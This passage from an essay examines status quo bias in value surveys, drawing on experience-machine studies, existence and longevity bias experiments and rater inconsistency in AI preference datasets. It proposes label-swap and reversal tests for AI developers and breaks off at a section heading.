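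The developer could then ask everyone which number users *should* see next month. This question also involves the downsides of acting and any moral difference between acting and allowing. If inaction affects these answers much more than it affects answers about what is better for users, people may be reluctant to act but not overrate the result of inaction. The experiment with pens gives some reason to expect this difference, since ownership affected the students' choices but not their ratings.

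Comparing the four groups reveals only average effects, so it can't show that any particular person's answers conflict. Bostrom and Ord's sequence is more useful for that, particularly in interviews. If someone opposed a rise to 20 but wouldn't cut back from it, an interviewer could ask what makes the two cases different. The person might name a drawback that the developer had overlooked, or change their mind about one of the cases.

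## What reversed scenarios showed in surveys on the experience machine

When a choice has no opposite change to ask about, researchers can reverse the whole scenario, so that people already have the option they were originally offered. Researchers have done this repeatedly with the experience machine, a thought experiment about whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel. This is probably the fullest example of checking a value survey for status quo bias.

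### Nozick's machine

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) quotes the 1974 passage in which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the thought experiment. The machine can give a person any experience they want. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and presumed that most people would say no.

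Many philosophers thought that this answer refuted hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine offers a more pleasant life than reality does.
2. Most people would still refuse it.
3. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for us, so hedonism is false.

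The third step is open to challenge because Nozick's readers already live in reality. They might refuse to plug in because they want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real.

### Learning that you are already in the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard tried this with students in a study published in 2010. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) reproduces one of the scenarios. In it, a Mr Smith comes to your door and explains that your brain is in an experience machine by mistake, and that everything you have experienced so far came from a computer program. You can go back to your real life, or stay connected and have Mr Smith remove your memory of the conversation.

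The versions differed in what was waiting outside, and each had only 24 respondents:

- When real life meant a maximum security prison, 87% stayed in the machine.
- When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed.
- In a neutral version that said only that life outside was nothing like the life so far, 59% stayed.

Most people would rather avoid prison, so the 87% is weak evidence of how much they value reality. The Monaco result is harder to reconcile with Nozick's argument, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and apparently very pleasant.

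De Brigard's explanation was that people have a status quo bias and prefer the life they have been living, whether real or simulated. More recently, in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) named risk aversion as another possible influence.

The study was too small to give precise figures. With 24 people, a result of 50% has a 95% interval from about 30% to 70%. De Brigard also didn't give any students Nozick's original question, so anyone who compares the two has to use a different sample. And the scenarios differ in much more than which life is current:

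| Feature | Nozick's version | De Brigard's reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The life you have now | Real | Simulated |
| How you would lose the people you know | By entering the machine | By leaving it |
| Evidence that the machine works | The description says so | You have used it all your life without noticing |
| What you know if you choose reality | Nothing new | Your whole past was a simulation |
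| What real life is like | Much as it is now | Prison, Monaco or unspecified |

Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, uses a similar reversal to discuss the machine's reliability and the loss of family. Weijers argues that both are tied to the status quo because they concern what people already have and know, and adds that if it is rational to prefer the relationships we already experience, even simulated ones, that still helps hedonists. This may be enough to defend hedonism, but a survey designer testing for bias still has to separate a preference for the current life from people's reasons for keeping it.

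To see why, suppose someone values contact with reality at 2 points, the machine's extra pleasure at 5, and their current relationships at 4, even if those relationships turn out to be simulated.

| Scenario | Value of reality | Value of the machine | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nozick's version | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 | Reality |
| Reversed version | 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Machine |

This person stays in their current life in both scenarios because their relationships are part of it, not because it is current. Reversing the scenario moves everything that belongs to the current life at once, including friends, habits and knowledge, so it can't show which of them matters.

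### Changing the scenario in steps

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to deal with the distractions more gradually. In August 2012, first-year philosophy and marketing students each answered one of seven versions. These three matter most here:

| Version | Favoured the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Nozick's original | 16% (13 of 79) |
| Advice for a stranger who has the offer of a place in a machine | 52% (43 of 82) |
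| The same, but the stranger has already spent half his life in a machine | 55% (42 of 77) |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about 34% of those who refused the machine in the original scenario gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Another 10% seemed to have imagined things that weren't in the scenario. If we excluded both groups, about 37 people would still have chosen reality and 13 the machine. These misunderstandings alone therefore can't explain why most people chose reality, although people's stated reasons are an imperfect guide to what moved them.

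In the other two versions, readers advised a stranger called Boris. They read that they had once tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than real life. They were told to assume that machines always work, ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends, and say what was best for Boris. Support for the machine was 36 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version, even though Boris's current life was still real.

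Readers who advise a stranger aren't giving up their own lives, so some of that rise may come from removing their attachment to what they have. But they also don't have to picture electrodes in their own brains or feel guilty about leaving their own children, and the wording had changed as well. We can't tell from the 36 points how much each of these contributed.

The last version was meant to neutralise the status quo. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, switching between them without noticing. Neither life is more familiar to him, and he must now choose one for good. Support for the machine was only 2 points higher in this version, a difference that could easily be chance.

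The difference was larger in an earlier run, in 2011, when 48% (45 of 93) favoured the machine for an ordinary stranger and 60% (75 of 124) favoured it for a stranger who had lived half the time in the machine and half outside it. The 2011 students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while the 2012 students read that people only felt as if they did. Pooling the two runs despite this change in wording gives an effect of about 8 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 18.

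The status quo may still have had more than a slight effect on answers to Nozick's question. When Weijers neutralised Boris's status quo, readers were already advising someone else, so there may have been little attachment to the status quo left to remove. The same change might have mattered more if people had been choosing for themselves. Weijers also added that nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine, so the status quo wasn't the only thing that changed.

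### Were people protecting their relationships?

Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's small samples and sparse description of the procedure. He also suggested that people might choose to stay in the machine because leaving would mean losing everyone they know. If so, their choice may be sensible, and the result needn't involve bias.

Smith tested this in 2011 with a more varied group from two countries. In one scenario, returning to reality meant starting again and forming new relationships, and 71% preferred to stay in the machine. In another, somebody had recreated the same people and surroundings in reality, so leaving involved no loss. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have considerably exaggerated the apparent status quo bias in De Brigard's results, but thinks a non-negligible amount would remain.

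Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, then tested the explanation more directly with American participants recruited online. One group of 140 considered a permanent place in a machine that would contain convincing versions of other people but no real ones, and 42% said that accepting would be the best thing for them. Another 101 people read the same description with an extra paragraph, which said that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and that there would be no further contact with any of them. In this second group, 68% would accept.

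The 26-point rise has a 95% interval of about 14 to 38 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It fits Smith's explanation well, as reality seems much less attractive once the people in it have gone.

However, the extra paragraph changed the status quo too. In the original version, people could keep their present life by refusing the machine, but in the new version, refusing meant living on without their friends and family. Someone attached only to their present life would have had little left to protect, and might have switched to accepting the machine for that reason. The paragraph also implied that everyone they trusted had judged the machine a good choice, which could act as a recommendation. And it removed any worry about abandoning people who needed them, although the question included an instruction to ignore this.

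A better comparison would keep the relationships and change the rest of the person's life. For example, researchers could ask people whether they would enter a machine with their real family and friends, all sharing one simulation. If most still refused, a wish to keep their relationships couldn't be the main reason.

### A pill instead of a machine

In a 2018 study that Buscicchi describes, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter an ordinary experience machine, but 53% would take a daily pill that made nearly all their experiences pleasurable for the rest of their lives, with no harm to their health.

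The pill is also a large and permanent departure from the status quo, so a general dislike of change doesn't explain why it was so much more popular. People may have preferred it because they value reality, and someone who takes the pill still lives in the real world. But that person also keeps their home, job and friends, and a pill is more familiar than a tank. Buscicchi thinks the pill shouldn't be compared with the machine, because it raises a different question, about whether our feelings should suit our circumstances.

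Hindriks and Douven also offered the machine to people who were asked to imagine that their future without it would be almost entirely unpleasant. Only 26% accepted, no more than for the ordinary machine. Buscicchi takes this as evidence that De Brigard's students weren't staying in the machine simply to avoid an unpleasant life. That may be too strong, because 87% of those students chose to stay when the alternative was prison and 50% when it was Monaco, so the pleasantness of the real life seems to have mattered a good deal to them.

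### Did trained philosophers do better?

Developers may not be able to rely on careful experts to ignore irrelevant details. In 2018, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers gave reasons that ignored or embellished the scenario, compared with 39% of the others. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," despite being instructed to ignore them.

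Some of these respondents may have objected to the question rather than misunderstood it. Still, replacing ordinary raters with experts probably wouldn't solve the problem.

### Rowland's objections

Rowland points out that De Brigard's reversed scenario has its own status quo bias. It makes the machine the current life, so people's attachment to their current life favours the machine instead of reality. If Nozick's version overstates how much people value reality, the reversed version may understate it by as much.

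The two scenarios can be more informative together if we treat them like the two halves of a label swap and count the consistent choosers. Suppose that the same kinds of people answered both, that only the status quo differed, and that nobody rejects a life because it is their current one. The consistent choosers are then the 16% who chose the machine in Nozick's version and the 41% who chose reality in De Brigard's neutral reversal, and about 72% of them (0.41 / 0.57) choose reality. The other 43% would stay wherever they were. These assumptions are certainly too generous, but the calculation shows that even if the status quo has a large effect, most of the people it doesn't sway could still value reality.

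Rowland also objects that the machine in Weijers's scenarios is far more pleasant than real life. Someone who values both reality and pleasure might choose the machine because it offers much more pleasure, so their choice wouldn't show that they think reality is worthless.

To test this, Rowland gave 81 people a new version of the Boris story. Boris has spent half his life in each world and had half of his most enjoyable experiences in each. He will be equally happy whichever he chooses. He will die if he doesn't choose, so he can't end up in either world by doing nothing. This time 73 of the 81, or 90%, chose reality.

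The result shows a clear preference, but not a strong one, because someone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters loses nothing by choosing the real life. Buscicchi calls this the "freebie problem" and also criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that everyone had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

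Rowland's and Weijers's results are compatible. People may prefer reality when they lose nothing by choosing it and still give it up for enough pleasure. A survey would have to vary the amount of pleasure on offer to find out how much is enough.

### Reversing a question about AI

What happened in the experience machine surveys could easily happen with the question about safety warnings. Suppose 80% of people want to keep the current 10 warnings instead of cutting them to 5, and a developer concludes that people value the extra protection. A colleague suspects status quo bias and writes a reversed version, in which people learn that a display fault has hidden half the warnings for the past year. They have seen only 5, have come to no more harm than before, and can now have the fault repaired. In this version, only 30% want to go back to 10.

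This result weakens the developer's conclusion. If most people had wanted 10 warnings whatever the circumstances, more of them would have asked for the repair. But it doesn't prove status quo bias, because besides changing the current number of warnings, the story gave people a year's evidence that 5 is safe, time to get used to fewer interruptions, and perhaps a reason to distrust the developer.

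An intermediate version would help. The current number stays at 10, but people read that another group of users saw 5 for a year and came to no more harm. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Version | Current number | Evidence that 5 is safe | Want 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | None | 80% |
| Intermediate | 10 | A year's use by other people | 45% |
| Reversed | 5 | A year's use by the respondents | 30% |

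Of the 50-point fall, 35 points appear before the current number changes, probably because of the evidence about safety. The remaining 15 points could come from the new status quo, but also from habit, distrust, or the fact that people find their own experience more convincing than other people's.

All three versions should go to randomly chosen groups from the same population, whereas De Brigard's and Weijers's figures don't come from groups chosen this way. The size of a step can also depend on the order of the steps, as it may have done with Boris, because someone who has already seen good evidence for 5 may care less about which number is current. Testing every combination of features would reveal this, but four features with two settings each would need 16 versions. It is usually more practical to list everything the reversal changes, ask a few people what else they assumed, and vary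 the two or three features that seem most likely to matter.

Smith doubts that even a well-designed survey would be enough. *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* argues that people who only imagine the choice lack the emotions they would feel if they faced it, and that this makes the tests "almost worthless". Weijers thinks this detachment helps people judge more rationally. Nobody can test this with a real experience machine, but a developer can let people use an assistant at each setting for a few weeks and compare their judgments with those of people who only read about the settings.

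## Comparing judgments of existing and hypothetical practices

People may think better of a practice just because it exists. To test for this, a researcher describes a practice as existing to some people and as newly proposed or long established to others, keeps the rest of the description the same, and compares the average ratings. People can rate one practice by itself in this test, rather than choosing between options as they do in a label swap, so the task is closer to scoring a single AI answer.

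Suppose users often ask an AI assistant whether employers should read messages that staff send on company devices, and the developer wants to know what people think. It describes an unnamed country and randomly gives each person one of three versions:

1. Employers there began reading these messages last year.
2. Employers there have read these messages for 30 years.
3. Employers there don't read these messages, but a proposed law would let them start next year.

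Everyone sees the same rules on what employers may read and the same summary of the effects, then rates the practice from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). *Existence bias* means treating something's existence as evidence that it is good, and would raise ratings of version 1 above those of version 3. *Longevity bias* means treating something's long existence as evidence that it is good, and would raise ratings of version 2 above those of version 1. Despite the names, neither is always a mistake, because a practice may have lasted for good reasons.

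Keeping everything else the same is hard. Only the third version mentions a law, and a proposal makes readers wonder who wants it and why they want it now. The developer could say in every version that the practice needs a law, that employers' groups support it and that unions oppose it.

### The existence and longevity experiments

In *The Existence Bias* (2009), the psychologists Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall reported five studies. In the first two, according to the abstract quoted in the blog post *Status Quo Institution Bias*, people evaluated an existing state more favourably than an alternative. One study concerned how many credit hours a degree should require in a student's main subject. The researchers told students that any change was ten years away, so they had no need to worry about disruption to their own degrees.

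In the third study, imagining an event made people think it more likely, which made them evaluate it more favourably. A proposed law that readers expect to pass might therefore get higher ratings than one they expect to fail, so the developer should tell every reader how likely the law is to pass. In the fourth study, people found a form more attractive when the researchers described it as more common. The fifth study found the effect in taste as well.

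The same three psychologists then ran five studies of longevity. As the University of Arkansas explains in *Longer is Better?*, they designed the later ones to remove explanations that the earlier ones had left open. Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition* adds some of the details:

| What people judged | What varied | Why the researchers chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A degree requirement | How long it had been in place | To extend the earlier work on existing rules |
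| Acupuncture (91 students) | 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years of use | Nobody chooses between options, so nobody risks a loss by changing |
| An abstract painting (29 students) | Painted in 1905 or 2005 | A painting doesn't need to work, so age isn't evidence that it does |
| A live oak tree | Its age | The same reason |
| A piece of chocolate | On sale for a few years or since 1937 | People can taste it for themselves |

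In every study, people gave higher ratings to whatever they believed was older. With only about 15 people per version, the painting study could detect only large differences, so the true effect may be much smaller than the one it found.

Everyone in the chocolate study ate the same chocolate. When asked to explain their ratings, nobody mentioned the brand's age or popularity, but people who believed the brand was older said taste had mattered more. The researchers concluded that people's reasoning and evaluations were separate processes in this study.

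People can be wrong about their reasons, though, so popularity may have influenced them even if they didn't mention it. They may have assumed that a brand that had lasted since 1937 must have pleased many customers. Expecting good chocolate may also have made it taste better, in which case the ratings accurately reflected what people experienced.

### Torture as an old or a new practice

Crandall and colleagues applied the same idea to torture, which many people consider deeply wrong. In an experiment published in 2009, they described torture either as something American soldiers had done for a long time or as unique to the War on Terror. People who read that it was a long-standing practice viewed it more favourably, according to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), a researcher's blog post.

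The two descriptions differ in more than the age of the practice. The second ties torture to one controversial war, so opponents of that war may have disliked torture for that reason. Readers may also infer that torture works if soldiers have used it for decades. The researcher behind the blog post had tested the effect of that belief separately, by telling some people that torture had helped to locate Osama bin Laden and others that it had not. Those who read that it had helped were more favourable to torture. Part of the 2009 result may therefore come from beliefs about effectiveness. A researcher could check this by telling both groups the same thing about whether torture works.

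Even if the inference about effectiveness is sound, it doesn't settle the moral question. A long history of torture could show that interrogators find it useful without showing that it is permissible. Similarly, if the developer asks whether reading staff messages catches leaks, 30 years of use is relevant, but it is much less relevant to whether staff have a right to privacy.

### Do later studies agree?

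Follow-up studies support these findings only in part. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases*, a 2016 paper, reports two studies in which people who resist change showed the expected pattern, but people who accept change rated long-standing or common things *less* favourably. It also reports a reanalysis of earlier data, apparently from the torture experiment, in which the Americans who favoured the long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican.

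An average can therefore hide two opposite effects. If half of a developer's raters add 0.8 points to a practice because it is old and the other half subtract 0.6, the average rises by only 0.1, and the developer may conclude that age hardly matters. If the developer hires mainly people who welcome change, describing message reading as 30 years old might even lower its rating. *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality* (Blanchar and Eidelman, 2021) reports that people likewise varied in how far they equated long existence with goodness, and that this predicted how legitimate they thought social inequality was.

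*Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo* (Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen, 2024) adapted the degree-rule design and didn't find that people rated the current rule as better. It did find that people preferred whichever politician was in office and whichever billboard law was in force. Eidelman also worked on the original experiments, so independent repeats would be especially useful.

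### Demanding more evidence for change

The 2024 studies were mainly about how much evidence people demand. In Study 1, 137 students each read one of three versions of a rule on how many credit hours a degree requires in its main subject. In the first, the rule currently required 32 hours and the university might change it to 38. In the second, it currently required 38 and the university might change it to 32. In the third, the university was creating a new programme and had to choose between 32 and 38, both of which other programmes already used.

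Students then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with statements such as "Strong reasons would be needed to use the requirement of 32 credit hours." They rated the same statements about a requirement of 38 hours. A higher score meant they demanded more evidence.

| Position of the rule | Evidence demanded |
| --- | --- |
| It would be a change | 6.36 |
| It was already in place | 5.34 |
| The programme was new, so neither rule was in place | 5.56 |

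The gap between 6.36 and 5.34 is about 0.7 standard deviations. Blanchar and colleagues pooled seven samples totaling 535 people and got 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.81.

However, the students didn't rate the current rule as better. On a scale from 1 (32 hours is better) to 9 (38 hours is better), the average was between 5.1 and 5.5 in every version. The first two versions had about 45 people each, and the difference between their averages had a margin of error of nearly 0.9 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest preference. Students who preferred the current rule also tended to demand more evidence for changing it.

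Asking people only which policy is better could miss this double standard. Suppose people think it equally good for employers to read staff messages or to leave them alone. A developer might conclude that they have no attachment to either policy. But if employers currently read the messages, people might demand five good arguments for stopping and only two for continuing. Raters could then find an AI answer poorly supported if it makes three good arguments for stopping, but convincing if it makes three equally good arguments for continuing. To detect this, the developer has to ask how strong the reasons for each policy would need to be, and vary which policy is current.

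Students' demands for the new programme were close to those for the current rule and clearly lower than those for a change. This suggests that people increase their demands for a change more than they reduce them for what exists. Blanchar and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Other programmes already used both rules, so students may have regarded each as a kind of status quo.

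Demanding more evidence for a change can be reasonable, because switching rules imposes burdens that keeping a rule or choosing one for a new programme does not. Those burdens could produce all three averages. The ten-year delay protected current students, but somebody would still have to redesign the degree.

Study 2 examined which information people look for by presenting 111 students with two city council candidates and varying which one was the incumbent. Students demanded more evidence to support the challenger (6.05 against 4.98). Of the five questions each student picked to have answered, an average of about 2.9 were about the challenger and 2.1 about the incumbent. They didn't favour flattering questions about the incumbent or hostile ones about the challenger, so they were scrutinising the challenger more closely rather than looking for confirmation that the incumbent was better.

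AI raters who can look things up before they judge may examine proposals more closely than existing practices. If so, they will probably find more of the proposals' faults, even if they search fairly. The developer could require them to read the same number of documents about each.

### When existence is evidence

People who rate an existing practice more highly may be reasoning well. Unworkable practices tend to disappear, so a practice's survival is some evidence that it works. Pacific Standard reports that Eidelman and colleagues accepted this about their own results, noting that time often weeds out inferior products.

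Probability theory gives a way to work out how much survival should count. If good practices survive each decade with probability g, and bad ones with probability b, then

odds that a practice is good after n decades = starting odds × (g / b)ⁿ

Suppose good practices have a 90% chance of surviving a decade and bad ones a 70% chance. A practice that began with even odds of being good has about a 56% chance of being good if it lasts one decade, and 68% if it lasts three. Someone who rates message reading higher when it has gone on for 30 years than when it has gone on for one could be making this calculation informally.

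But if g and b are equal, survival is no evidence of whether a practice is good. The meaning of "good" also matters. Employers decide whether to keep reading messages, so the practice may last because it suits them, even if it makes their staff miserable. Its survival would then be evidence that it is good for employers, which may not be what the developer asked about.

A researcher has to remove or equalise this evidence to find out whether people overrate existing practices. Each of the following controls does this only partly.

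#### Equal information

Blanchar and colleagues' Study 3 gave 130 students the same evidence about billboards and varied whether the city's law allowed or prohibited them. The evidence was a table with eight categories, said to come from a preliminary investigation. One version of the table had four categories that supported allowing billboards, two that supported prohibiting them and two that were neutral. A second version favoured prohibition by the same margin, and a third was evenly split.

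Students rated how well the evidence justified keeping the law or changing it. When the evidence was evenly split, they rated keeping the law at 5.95 and changing it at 4.95. When the evidence favoured the current law, they rated keeping it at 6.23, but when the evidence favoured the alternative by the same margin, they rated changing the law at only 5.28.

They also gave a final recommendation, where 1 means prohibiting billboards and 9 means allowing them:

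| Evidence | Recommendation when the law prohibits billboards | Recommendation when the law allows them | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours prohibiting | 4.06 | 4.92 | 0.86 |
| Evenly split | 4.33 | 6.13 | 1.80 |
| Favours allowing | 5.49 | 5.75 | 0.26 |

Each row holds the evidence constant, and in all three rows students were more favourable to billboards when the law already allowed them. Each cell had only about 22 students, so the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

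Even with equal information about both laws, people can still treat the current law's existence as evidence in its favor. Students may have assumed that the city had considered the matter carefully when it passed the law, and treated this as a ninth category in the table. That would be sensible when the investigation is preliminary and evenly split. The law's existence should matter less when the evidence is thorough, because a long, well-run trial of both laws would reveal most of what people could only guess from the current law's survival. A developer could test this by giving some people a brief summary of the effects of message reading and others the results of a large trial. If the current practice has the same advantage in both groups, people are probably not using its existence just to fill gaps in the evidence.

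#### A stated arbitrary origin

Another control is to tell people that the practice arose by accident. Tworek and Cimpian argue in *Why Do People Tend to Infer “Ought” From “Is”?* that people usually explain common practices by features of the things involved. For example, when asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, they think of the roses' beauty. This makes giving roses seem good, even if the real explanation has little to do with beauty. The paper reports five studies with 629 children and adults.

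In one experiment described by the University of Illinois, adults read that paper money is rectangular because of "a historical happenstance", or that people give flowers on Valentine's Day because florists marketed them effectively. Afterwards they were less likely to think that the way things are is good or should continue. This suggests that people had assumed there was a good reason for these practices, and became less sure of this when they read a different explanation.

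A practice that began by accident may still have survived because it was useful. Rectangular banknotes, for example, may have lasted because they stack neatly and fit in wallets. For message reading, the developer could say that a software supplier switched the feature on by mistake 30 years ago and no employer has reviewed it since. This removes most of the reason to think that anyone found it useful. But it also makes employers sound careless, which could lower ratings by itself. The proposed version therefore needs an equally unflattering origin, such as a clause that somebody copied into the draft law by mistake.

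#### An unfamiliar society

People have no habits, loyalties or personal stake tied to a practice in an imaginary society. Hussak and Cimpian described a planet called Teeku, where one group, the Blarks, has far more money than another, the Orps. The University of Illinois reports that most participants explained the gap by traits of the two groups, such as the Blarks being smarter or working harder, rather than by outside causes. Participants who gave these explanations were more likely to think the wealth gap was fair, both on Teeku and in their own society. Children aged 4, 5 and 8 showed the same link.

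PsyPost's *What's the psychology behind the belief that the world is fair?* adds that children were almost twice as likely to mention the Blarks' own qualities as their neighbourhood, family or history. None of the participants had anything to lose on Teeku, so self-interest can't explain why some of them defended its arrangements.

However, people can still treat existence as evidence in an unfamiliar setting. Participants had so little information about Teeku that they had to guess why the Blarks were rich, and "they work harder" is a possible but convenient explanation. People who already consider such gaps fair may also look for an explanation to match, rather than judging the gap fair because of the explanation. A study in which the gap always exists also can't show how people would judge the same gap if it were proposed. A developer who uses an imaginary country for message reading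 therefore still needs both an existing and a proposed version.

#### A practice that has ended

Another version could separate a practice's track record from its current existence. It would say that employers read messages for 30 years but stopped last month because their software supplier went bankrupt. Although the practice is no longer current, people have as much reason to think it works as they would if it had continued.

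Suppose people rate message reading at 4.0 when it is only a proposal, 4.7 when it lasted 30 years and has just ended, and 4.9 when it has lasted 30 years and continues. Most of the 0.9-point gap between the first and last versions then comes from the track record, and at most 0.2 points come from the practice being current. The developer would still have to decide how much of the 0.7-point increase the track record justifies. Raters may also see the end of the practice as evidence against it, since employers who valued it could have found another supplier.

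### Comparing people who live under different arrangements

Researchers can survey people who already live in different situations instead of describing those situations to them. Hartman, Doane and Woo did this in the survey of Californian electricity customers that Kahneman and colleagues describe. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of customers with reliable service preferred what they had, while only 5.7% preferred what customers with unreliable service had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and only 5.8% preferred what the other group had.

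Support for reliable service was 54 percentage points higher among those who already had it. If the two groups had the same needs and tastes, and the status quo didn't matter, they should have given roughly the same answers. Bostrom and Ord think emotional attachment is a less likely explanation here than it was for students who kept their mugs. The survey was also about a service people knew from daily life, so it avoids the worry that they were reacting to a few words in an imaginary story.

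But nobody assigned customers to their supply at random, so *self-selection* could explain part of the gap. Someone who works from home on a computer has a reason to avoid an area with frequent outages, while someone who mostly wants cheap power may be happy there. Few people choose a home for its electricity supply, so self-selection probably can't account for a gap of 54 points. Areas with poor supply may also differ in other ways, such as income or how many homes have electric heating, which would affect what people want even if they never thought about outages when they moved.

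*Adaptation* may matter more. People who have lived with outages for years may have bought a generator or a gas stove. A more reliable supply is then worth less to them, and they are right not to pay extra for it. People with a reliable supply may have filled their homes with equipment that depends on it. Both groups' preferences depend on the status quo, because each would have adapted differently to the other's supply. Having adapted is a good reason for a preference, so this dependence isn't a bias.

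The same problems would arise if the developer compared staff at companies that read messages with staff at companies that don't. Suppose each group has 100 workers, half of them object to the practice, and nobody changes their mind. If 20 objectors leave companies that read messages for companies that don't, 30 of the 80 workers who stay object (38%), compared with 70 of the 120 workers in the other group (58%). The developer would find a 20-point gap even though nobody's judgment depends on the status quo. Workers who stay may also adapt by sending private messages from their own phones, so that the practice really does bother them less.

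A better opportunity arises when the arrangement changes for reasons unrelated to the people living under it. If one company buys another and starts reading the new staff's messages, the developer could survey those staff before the purchase, soon afterwards and a year later, alongside staff at a similar company where nothing changed. A gradual rise in approval over the year would fit adaptation well, but a rise within days would be hard to explain that way. The developer should also track who quits, because average approval will rise if the strongest objectors leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

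## Building the tests into preference datasets and public surveys

AI developers already collect ratings in bulk, so they could add label swaps and reversal questions fairly cheaply. They would first need to know how much ratings vary when nothing relevant changes. If a rater's scores often move by 30 points for no clear reason, a 10-point change after a label swap is weak evidence of status quo bias in that rater.

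### How steady are existing ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two datasets. In PRISM, people in 75 countries scored replies from language models. In PluriHarms, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100.

Some people in PRISM scored an identical prompt and reply more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the assistant answered a simple greeting with an offer of help. The researchers examined 44 repeats with differences of 15 to 90 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. They selected only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. The rest of the conversation may also have been different each time.

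Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that they considered equivalent but differently worded:

| What both requests were about | Average harm scores | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% (5 of 100) |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% (20 of 90) |
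| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% (22 of 91) |

Of the 281 paired scores, 47 (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. The scores come from three pairs of requests that one researcher judged equivalent. The Goldman Sachs pair isn't quite equivalent, since one request is about the degrees that senior executives hold and the other is about where the chief executive studied.

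Wording clearly moved the average only in the reactor pair, where people scored the version about "ignoring alarms" 15 points higher. In the app pair, a fifth of people changed their scores a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Those changes could be noise, but we can't tell without repeating identical questions. The distinction also matters for label swaps, because a label that moves the average trains the reward model on a systematic error, while noise makes the dataset less precise.

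Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey of 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to equivalent requests.

Their most striking result, mentioned earlier, is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the data in the paper's appendix put the figure at 11%. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts together.

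Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests, with 64% in the middle of their harm scale, and a few votes can flip a close verdict. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary across prompts on one theme with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A careful rater who gives low scores to mild privacy requests and high scores to severe ones can look inconsistent by this measure.

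These results show that a developer needs a noise baseline before it can interpret one person's change of mind. They don't measure status quo bias, because neither rewording a request about a reactor nor showing someone the same greeting twice changes which option is current. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, more widely used RLHF datasets lack even the repeated and reworded items needed to estimate that baseline.

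### Can training raters fix the problem?

A developer might instead tell raters to ignore what assistants currently do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested how far instructions and interfaces can change recorded preferences in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their raters compared routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game, where each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50.

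Raters can sensibly judge part of a route in at least two ways. They can add up the points collected so far, or they can judge how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best available ones, a measure called regret. A vehicle that picks up a nearby coin may be ahead on points even though it has turned away from the goal. An algorithm that learns from the raters' comparisons relies on an assumption about which rule they use, and it can draw the wrong conclusions if they use another.

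The researchers tried three ways to make people follow a chosen rule:

- Showing raters the relevant totals brought their choices close to the rule. This isn't possible in most real tasks, because nobody knows the correct scores in advance.
- Training raters in the rule also worked well. But when trained raters had to apply what they had learned in a new setting, their choices no longer followed one of the rules, perhaps because the task was too tiring.
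- Changing only the question helped with some rules in some settings.

So a developer could probably train raters until the status label affected their answers less, though the new answers would not necessarily be better. In the game, the researchers knew how many points each route earned, but nobody has a similar way to check the right number of safety warnings. Raters who have learned to disregard current practice may also disregard sound evidence from it.

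Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will shape a learning system. A rater who thinks assistants are already too cautious might exaggerate to make the next model less cautious. Every version of a label swap should therefore give raters the same description of how the developer will use their answers.

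### Do surveys and datasets record what is current?

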